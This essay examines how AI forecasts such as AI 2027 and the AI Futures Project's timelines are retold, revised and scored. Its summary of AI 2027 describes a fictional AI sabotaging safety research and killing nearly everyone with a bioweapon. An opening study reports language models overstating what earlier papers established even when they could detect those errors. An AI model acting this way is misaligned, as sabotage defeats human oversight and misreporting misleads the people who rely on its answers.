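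Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six frontier systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied various research questions. For 40 of the questions, taken from newly accepted conference papers, the right answer was no. When Zyskind asked Astra for a plain yes or no, it got 98% of these right. In its ordinary answers, it clearly said that the question was open in only 8% of cases, and usually suggested that earlier papers had already done most of the research.

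The models often overstated what those papers had established. On the same 40 questions, three of the systems described a cited paper 43 times as answering nearly all of the question, and 34 of these descriptions were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check each paper separately, they rejected 31 of the 34, so they could detect errors that they still made when writing an answer.

Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was open, but their ordinary answers differed more from those judgements. Building each answer from Astra's separate judgement and its checks of the papers raised its share of clear answers from 8% to 95%. Zyskind studied claims about past research, not forecasts, and relied on other AI models to classify the answers. But a reader could easily try the method on a forecast by asking a model for a summary, then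 giving it the summary and the original in a new session and asking whether each date, condition and probability matches.

That check works only if the original is careful. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields, a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion. It tested only one model, but the advice that follows applies to people as well, since many readers never get past the abstract. Machine-learning papers may also be growing less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging language in them fell by 22.8% after language models came into wide use, while assertive language stayed about the same. Authors may be letting AI tools edit out their "may" and "might", but changes in the papers' topics and authors over the same years could also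 explain the drop.

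## What happened to the AI 2027 forecast as it was retold?

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over AI research. Its retellings are unusually easy to trace because its authors have kept publishing new forecast dates and have corrected other people's versions of the old ones.

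In the story, AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. By the end of that year, AI is superintelligent. After signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they switch to a safer way of building AI, and it works.

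### A scenario with forecasts attached

Kokotajlo and colleagues described the story as their best guess and said their goal was "predictive accuracy", but they also called it "one of many possible futures". They put numerical forecasts in a panel beside the text and explained their dates in separate documents. AI 2027 opens with a plain forecast that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. A critic therefore has to say whether they are disputing the story, the numbers beside it or the opening forecast.

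Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as timing and government involvement. They filled in other details that they knew were improbable. For example, Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI has in the story.

The team also didn't just choose the likeliest event for each month, because the resulting story would have had too few shocks. Lifland gave the example of a shocking event with a 3% chance of happening each month. Choosing the likeliest outcome would leave it out every month, but the chance of at least one such event in two years is about 52%.

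When the team began writing AI 2027 in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication, 2027 was no longer anyone's median. Kokotajlo's had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team kept the original dates. They could defend 2027 because they all still considered it one of the most likely years.

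AI 2027 did not state on its front page until 22 November 2025, when a note was added, that 2027 had been its writers' modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. They had stressed their uncertainty elsewhere from the start. Lifland said they wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. But few people who hear the name "AI 2027" will read the note.

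### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project now uses three main milestones. The first, the Automated Coder, replaces a company's software engineers. The second, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The third, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it is what the group means when it gives dates for AGI.

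| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median for the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
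| August 2026 | | | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April 2026 dates for AGI come from subtracting a year and a half, the amount by which both authors said their medians had moved. The coding columns start in January 2026 because the group's earlier forecasts were for a slightly different milestone, the superhuman coder.

The AI Futures Project estimates that Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. The first two dates are guesses based on the probability he gave for human-level AI by 2040, which was 30% and then 40%, because he hadn't given a median. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021.

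AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in April. The group had switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added results for three new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for the task time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at 80% success from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

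Lowering that requirement from three years to one was a judgement. It removed log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, that brought the date forward by about six months, more than a third of the total change in Kokotajlo's median. A reader who saw only "late 2029 to mid-2028" might reasonably have attributed the whole change to new measurements.

In November 2026 the group changed both the milestone and how it stated the date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

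Neither statement can be listed as a median, but the change was clearly large. In August, Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland had given the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, only a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030.

The definition also became looser. In the same update, Lifland and colleagues describe Top-Expert-Dominating AI as able to automate all white-collar work. An AI could match the best surgeon's diagnosis or the best lawyer's argument and still be too expensive, or know too little about a firm's business, to replace the firm's staff. A journalist who relied only on this description would misreport what was being forecast.

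### The newspapers' mistakes in January 2026

When the group published later dates at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that the authors had postponed the end of the world. The AI Futures Project replied in January with a list of their errors:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident that some milestone would arrive in 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with the output of the new model when every input was set to its median. The Post also compared the old mode with new medians that Kokotajlo had given in a tweet.
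- The same four took the dates displayed on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, although the site was using Lifland's settings.

Together these errors could make a moderate change look much larger. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The model's date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI under Lifland's settings was about mid-2036. Anyone who compared that date with the 2027 in the scenario's title, and attributed both to Kokotajlo, would have concluded that his forecast was now about nine years later.

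The Inc headline, which began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", also got the story wrong. Humanity survives until 2030 in the race ending and doesn't die out in the other ending.

The newspapers did get the direction right, since both authors expected AGI later than before. The group also accepted some of the blame, calling the comparison of mode with median "tricky since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". The website already said at the top left whose settings it used, but the group still changed the default to Kokotajlo's. That was sensible, because reporters were writing about Kokotajlo and most visitors look at the date before the explanation.

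### The authors' grades for their own scenario

The scenario's early chapters describe months that have now passed, so the authors have compared them with events. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. In August, Lifland and colleagues repeated the comparison and estimated 70% to 90%.

In the story, AI automates coding in about March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, that would take 35 months (23 divided by 0.65), until about March 2028. At 70% to 90% of the pace, it would take 26 to 33 months, until some time between about May and the end of 2027.

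Both percentages seem to describe the average pace since publication. If they do, and were calculated in the same way, reality must have moved at between 85% and 160% of the story's pace from April to August to raise the average that much. The average can therefore be below 100% even while reality is catching up with the story.

These grades deserve some caution because the authors graded themselves, and a single percentage doesn't show which predictions did well. The early chapters were also easier to predict. They mostly describe AI agents becoming more useful and more expensive, and success there is weak evidence for the theft, sabotage and takeover predicted later.

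Kokotajlo and colleagues note that his earlier scenario, from August 2021, anticipated export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, although it "got many things wrong".

### What METR estimated in November 2026

The main source the November update credits is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that work on well-specified tasks was going at about twice its previous pace, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this estimate to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so it may not have been unanimous.

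METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up ("perhaps about 80 percent" in Bot Mutiny's summary) and thought that other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

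The public can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers. It is somewhat reassuring that METR took no payment from Anthropic and could say which conclusions depended on redacted material, but outsiders can't know whether they would have reached the same figures.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the redactions as a sign that the redacted case is stronger than the published one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) That is possible, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Readers who can't see the evidence shouldn't count it for either side.

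Some information was lost even before METR published. Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are true of 1.97, but someone who read only "less than two" might have guessed 1.3.

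In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. A summary that mentioned only the threshold would be far more alarming than the review.

### From "about twice" to a date

METR's estimate describes the present, so somebody had to add assumptions to get a forecast from it. Cotra did this within a day, and the steps show how much a forecaster has to supply:

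1. Better models come from more training compute and from better algorithms. If algorithms alone account for a doubling of overall progress, they must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a factor of two to three.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
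3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. This brings Cotra to about ten times, with wide uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. But staff reports are unreliable, and the squaring in the second step depends on the assumed balance between labour and computing power. If researchers' work mattered twice as much as experiments, the exponent would be 1.5 instead of 2, giving a range of about 2.8 to 5.2 times.

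Lifland and colleagues instead combined "about twice" with "about 80%" to get a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, which is about what raising 2 to the power of 0.8 gives. Replacing the 2 with 1.3 gives 1.2, and replacing it with 3 gives 2.4. Using the 1.4 that METR found when it included other developers' models gives only 1.3.

They then kept only the simulation runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median date became later, because progress in the remaining runs was growing more slowly.

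But hardly any runs had matched. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive. A result that surprising can mean that the world has changed, that the model was wrong or that the measurement is off.

A small example shows how much the last possibility matters. Suppose that METR would be ten times as likely to report what it did if the speed-up really was at least 1.7 than if it was smaller. Starting from 4%, the chance that it really was that large rises to

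(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) = 0.29.

Keeping only the matching runs treats this 29% as 100%. The factor of ten is invented, and the authors had other evidence that would raise the result. But their February date doesn't account for any doubt about METR's figure. If the model was wrong, the few runs that matched may also have done so for the wrong reasons.

The authors also made other estimates. Their simplest extrapolation, of AI's judgement in choosing research directions, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The estimates are encouragingly close, but most of the methods rely on data from the same company. The authors also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, although they thought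 these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

### "After all"

The second half of the November post's title is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". "Looks like" is a hedge, but the title leaves out the milestone, the probability and the condition that nobody deliberately slows down. "Intelligence explosion" also suggests a much bigger development than a Superhuman AI Researcher. In AI 2027, the explosion continues to superintelligence, but the authors gave even Top-Expert-Dominating AI only a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

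"After all" in the November title causes a different problem. It suggests that the group had predicted 2027, lost confidence in that date and then been proved right. The group had already complained in January about newspapers that treated 2027 as its confident prediction.

The same post calls for an urgent pause in frontier AI development, or at least a substantial slowdown. If governments and companies took this advice, the missing condition would no longer hold and the forecast would no longer apply.

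In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar estimates how much the assumption of no slowdown affects the forecast dates. A panel of forecasters from the Swift Centre gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing would delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI by at least a year. Adding the panel's forecasts to the group's own dates made the median seven to nine months later. A forecaster's median of December 2027 without a slowdown would become July to September 2028. The calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however fast AI advances, which seems doubtful, since alarming progress is the most likely reason for one.

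### What the retellings kept

AP (2026) reported METR's estimate on the day it was published, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) followed the next morning. Two weeks later, after the new forecasts had come out, the military news site Defense One published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

| Retelling | What it kept | What it changed or left out |
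|---|---|---|
| AP's summary line: Anthropic is developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago" | The central estimate | The range, the kind of task and the period of comparison |
| EconoTimes' headline and the line below it | The benchmark, the starting month, and doubt about the size and cause | The kind of task |
| Mowshowitz: "CI ~1.3x-3x" | The range and the period of comparison | An informal remark became a confidence interval |
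| Lifland and colleagues' opening paragraph | The range, the 80% guess and an "if they're right" | The kind of task |
| The title of the same post | "Looks like" | The milestone, the probability and the slowdown condition |
| Croxton's headline: "superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year" | "May" | The milestone, the probability and the slowdown condition |

AP's "a year ago" gives the wrong baseline. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress before then, but a year before AP's story was November 2025, when the faster period had already begun. If the pace has been steady since then, Anthropic is moving no faster than it was a year ago.

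"CI" is also the wrong label for the range 1.3 to 3, which was an informal judgement with no percentage attached. METR's confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and it covers the growth in test scores. Anyone who reads 1.3 to 3 as a 95% interval will think that METR almost ruled out a speed-up of 1.2.

Mowshowitz also quotes Cotra, labelled "(METR)", as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR, but had written that these were personal opinions, and that Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Without that disclaimer, readers can easily mistake the opinion for a METR finding.

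Headlines about what "experts say" can make this evidence look broader than it is. Cotra's post, the AI Futures Project's new dates and much of the later commentary respond to one assessment of one company. Cotra also thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on a draft. Their agreement is some evidence, since any of them could have found a flaw, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement among several teams with separate data.

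### Does frequent revision make the forecasts unreliable?

Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later throughout 2025, and his date for the Automated Coder then moved about two years earlier between January and August 2026. A company that had planned around any one of these dates would soon have had to plan again. A sceptic might say that a forecast that changes this much in eight months was never worth much.

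A good forecaster should expect future changes in their probability for a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, to average out to zero. If they can tell that the next change will be upwards, they should make it now. Long runs of changes in one direction therefore suggest that a forecaster reacts too slowly. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, then later twice, then earlier again in every update of 2026.

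Medians are an imperfect test of this, because a median can move even when the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. The invented forecast in the section on uncertainty gave 2027 a 16% chance and had its median in 2030. If 2027 passes without the milestone, the forecaster has to scale the remaining 84% up to 100%, and the median moves to 2031. But this effect can explain only a little of the change in Kokotajlo's median during 2025, since he can't have expected AGI to be very likely that year.

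Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who changed their forecasts after METR's assessment should have made many of those changes months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying that their research was speeding up, and six weeks before the assessment Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Waiting for METR was still reasonable for anyone who distrusts companies' claims about themselves, but that distrust doesn't explain why a model would assign a probability of less than 4% to a figure only slightly higher than one Anthropic was about to publish.

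In the group's defense, forecasters who never change their forecasts are ignoring evidence. The group revised its dates in both directions, usually gave its reasons, and published the old dates next to the new ones, which made criticism like this possible. Its August ranges were also wide enough to allow for its November views. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

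Forecasters also commonly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had made the same error.

The revisions look more like honest updating than unreliability, though the group probably updated too slowly in mid-2026 and may have gone too far in November. Its median dates have repeatedly moved by a year or more within a few months, so the current ones will probably move that much again, in either direction.

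Mowshowitz accepts much of the November evidence but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it has no fallback in case nothing decisive happens that year.

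## How are forecasts checked once the date arrives?

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by judging how fast events had moved compared with the story. A forecast that gives a probability for an event with a fixed test needs no such judgement, because anyone can score it with a formula. The usual one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)².

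A forecast's score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If they say 100% to sound confident, they can expect a worse score of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Counting right and wrong calls would treat both forecasts as the same "yes".

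A Brier score means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about late 2025 and then scored several models on them. Gemini 3 Pro got 0.134 and GPT-5 got 0.149. About 29% of the questions resolved "yes", so a forecaster who knew only that rate and answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. That is a fairer baseline for these questions than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Some scorers also add the squared error on "no", which doubles every score, so scores from different contests may not be comparable.

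Rare events cause a different problem. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, people who say 0% will have a slightly better record than people who correctly say 2%. There is a 36% chance that the catastrophe doesn't happen in the first 50 years.

### How many outcomes it takes

One outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Each question produces a single yes or no, as Bosse and colleagues point out, so telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes many questions. If events a forecaster calls 60% likely really happen 70% of the time, a checker would need about 180 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the error by the usual statistical standard. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest between top forecasters and AI systems, has about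 fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

Questions about AI are rarely independent, because one strong new model can raise the scores on ten benchmarks in the same week. If the outcomes of *n* questions have an average correlation of *r*, they tell a checker about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent questions would. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is only about three. A forecaster who missed all 20 may have made just one mistake, such as expecting a model a few months too late.

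The checker can make mistakes too. An expert carefully rechecked 100 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues had resolved automatically and found four wrong resolutions. Three questions should have been cancelled, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. If somebody gives an event a 5% chance and the checker wrongly records that it happened, the score rises from 0.0025 to 0.9025.

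### The Millennium Prize question

In mid-2025 the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that this would happen by the end of 2040, while a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%.

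The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the median expert's figure for the end of 2030 as 20.4%. It also gives the forecasts of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who co-wrote the LEAP report: 2% by the end of 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, followed in November.

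Neither proof settles the LEAP question by itself, because the question's criteria require credible reports by the Clay institute that somebody has found a solution. If people found the solution with AI's help, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". If there are no credible reports by the deadline, the answer is "no".

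Mayland read the institute's own rules before answering. It recognises a solution only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution would therefore have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, which is why he gave 2%. On this reading, OpenAI's proof can't count before September 2028, and the forecasts will probably score as follows:

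| Deadline | Forecast | Probable answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Mayland: 2% | No | 0.0004 |
| End of 2030 | Median expert: 20.4% | Yes, if the institute accepts a proof in time | 0.63 |
| End of 2030 | Mayland: 40% | The same | 0.36 |
| End of 2040 | Median expert: 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| End of 2040 | Mayland: 80% | Yes | 0.04 |

Mayland may get an almost perfect score for giving a 2% chance that something would happen by a date more than a year after it actually happened. He forecast the answer to the question well, but a reader who took the 2% as his view of what AI could do in mathematics would have been badly misled. The criteria leave some doubt about his score, because they mention reports of a solution and not the award of the prize. If the institute reported a solution in 2027 and LEAP accepted that, the 2% would score 0.96.

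The experts' 60% forecast for a solution by 2040 was on the right side of 50%, since "by 2040" includes 2026, so it would be wrong to say that they missed by 14 years. The 2030 forecast is more informative. The median expert gave 20.4%, which, if spread evenly over the period, implies roughly a 5% chance of a solution by September 2026, or nearer 7% if the expert had allowed for the two-year wait. The early arrival therefore suggests that the median expert expected slower progress than occurred. It is weaker evidence about individual panellists, because it favours someone who said 81% by 2040 over someone who said 30% by a factor of only 2.7.

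Mayland's forecast for 2030 was almost twice the median, mostly because of a remark by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Early in 2025 Hassabis said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem, and later press coverage suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. The date was nearly right, but a different company published the solution. Mayland guessed that other panellists hadn't seen the remark, or that the institute's rules had lowered their forecasts. If he was right about the rules, some of the gap between the panel's forecasts and what happened came from those rules rather than from the panellists' views about AI.

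### Records of forecasts about AI

The largest scored set of older forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

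| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The experts had given the olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters had, but the experts' Brier score would still be 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, both close to the worst possible. The four results also provide less evidence than four independent results would, because better language models caused all of them.

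The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't underestimate change in every field. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million.

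Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

A single day can determine whether a forecast looks too low or too high. In August 2021 a research group at Berkeley set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score on the MATH benchmark as of 30 June 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the best score at the start was 6.9%, the forecast was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. The 50.3% score came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked too optimistic.

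In the same contest, forecasters also underestimated performance on MMLU, predicting a score of 57% when the result was 68%. But they overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool a classifier.

A year later the errors were smaller. MATH reached 69.6%, slightly below Steinhardt's median, and MMLU came out above his median for that benchmark. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranks the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt ahead of the tournament's AI experts, followed by superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues repeat this ranking and call Metaculus and Steinhardt the "best calibrated", but two questions are too few to establish calibration, a limit Steinhardt also mentions.

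Recent one-year forecasts have been better on benchmarks than on the wider effects of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting powerful AI soon. These are some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
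| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The revenue error came partly from an old starting figure. The survey showed $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents seemed to expect revenue to triple at most, and even tripling the newer figure gives only $19.2 billion.

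Newer LEAP forecasts have also been too low. Late in 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

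Early results like this can mislead, because a forecast about 2030 can prove too low before the year ends but can't prove too high until it's over. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 100 milestones a 50% chance each of arriving by 2030, and ten have arrived after a year. None of the other 90 can count as a miss yet. Anyone who scored only those ten would see that every "50%" event had happened and wrongly conclude that the forecaster was too cautious. Steinhardt and Epoch AI avoided this bias by comparing forecasts with results on a date fixed in advance.

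Readers can't yet use a good short-term record to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with people's estimates of long-term risk. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

### Ninety per cent of "the code"

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve (transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The 90% forecast was due between June and September 2025, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, or whether to count lines, accepted changes or something else.

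Whether a forecast that AI will write 90% of code comes true can depend heavily on whose code is counted. If half of the world's code came from firms where AI wrote 90% of it and the other half from firms where it wrote none, the worldwide share would be 45%, but many managers could truthfully say that the prediction had come true at their firms.

Anthropic's own figure is among the most favorable to the forecast. In an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, 18 months after the forecast and a year after its window ended. Rentier Digital's *Anthropic Said AI Might Build Itself. Then Filed for IPO*, a blog post from June 2026, puts the share of merged code at 80% and says that Amodei had predicted this 15 months earlier and that "It arrived". But he had predicted 90% within six months.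 If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, Anthropic reached 90% some time between June and September 2026, nine to twelve months late.

A fair entry in a record of forecasts would be "came true at Anthropic, about a year late". Anthropic's figure doesn't show whether the forecast came true for code worldwide. The delay matters little to someone planning a career in programming, but it matters a lot to someone who had to decide in March 2025 whether to hire programmers that summer.

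In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin may be reasonable for forecasts many years ahead, but it is at least twice as long as the whole period he gave for the 90%, and he didn't mention it when he made that forecast.

In the March 2025 talk, he did put a number on another forecast, saying he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields. Taken as 75%, this forecast will score 0.06 if it comes true by March 2029 and 0.56 if it doesn't, but it can be scored only if people first agree on a test. The percentage doesn't apply to Anthropic's forecast about early 2027, which has a shorter window.

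### OpenAI's research intern

In 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in September 2026 it declared the goal met. It doesn't appear to have published a test for this beforehand. An intern might be someone who runs an experiment that a supervisor designed, or someone who takes a vague question and produces a usable result in ten weeks. AI agents could be able to do one of these long before the other.

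OpenAI's count of agent workdays shows heavy use, but not that the agents worked as well as an intern. OpenAI may well be right that they do, but it chose the goal, decided what the goal meant and judged the result, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence would have made it admit failure.

The announcement is therefore evidence of what OpenAI believes, but only weak evidence that its prediction came true. OpenAI still has more than a year to make its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, easier to check. It could publish a set of research problems now, along with a time limit, a pass mark and the names of outside judges.

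### Revised forecasts

Readers can check a revised forecast only if the old versions remain visible. A record needs the date of each version, the reason for the change and the original wording. An invented example might look like this:

| Version | Date | Chance of the milestone by the end of 2028 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 January 2026 | 30% | First forecast |
| 2 | 14 June 2026 | 45% | A new model did better than expected |
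| 3 | 2 October 2026 | 40% | Correction: version 2 counted one test result twice |

Without the last column, readers would probably think the fall to 40% meant that AI had slowed down. A forecaster who changes the definition of the milestone is making a new forecast and should start a new table.

The score also depends on which versions of a forecast are counted. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance for nine-tenths of the time before it happens, then switches to 90%. Scoring only the last version gives 0.01, but averaging over the whole period gives 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.58. Metaculus has another way to handle late changes, which is to score the forecasts people hold at a "spot scoring time", often a few days after a question opens.

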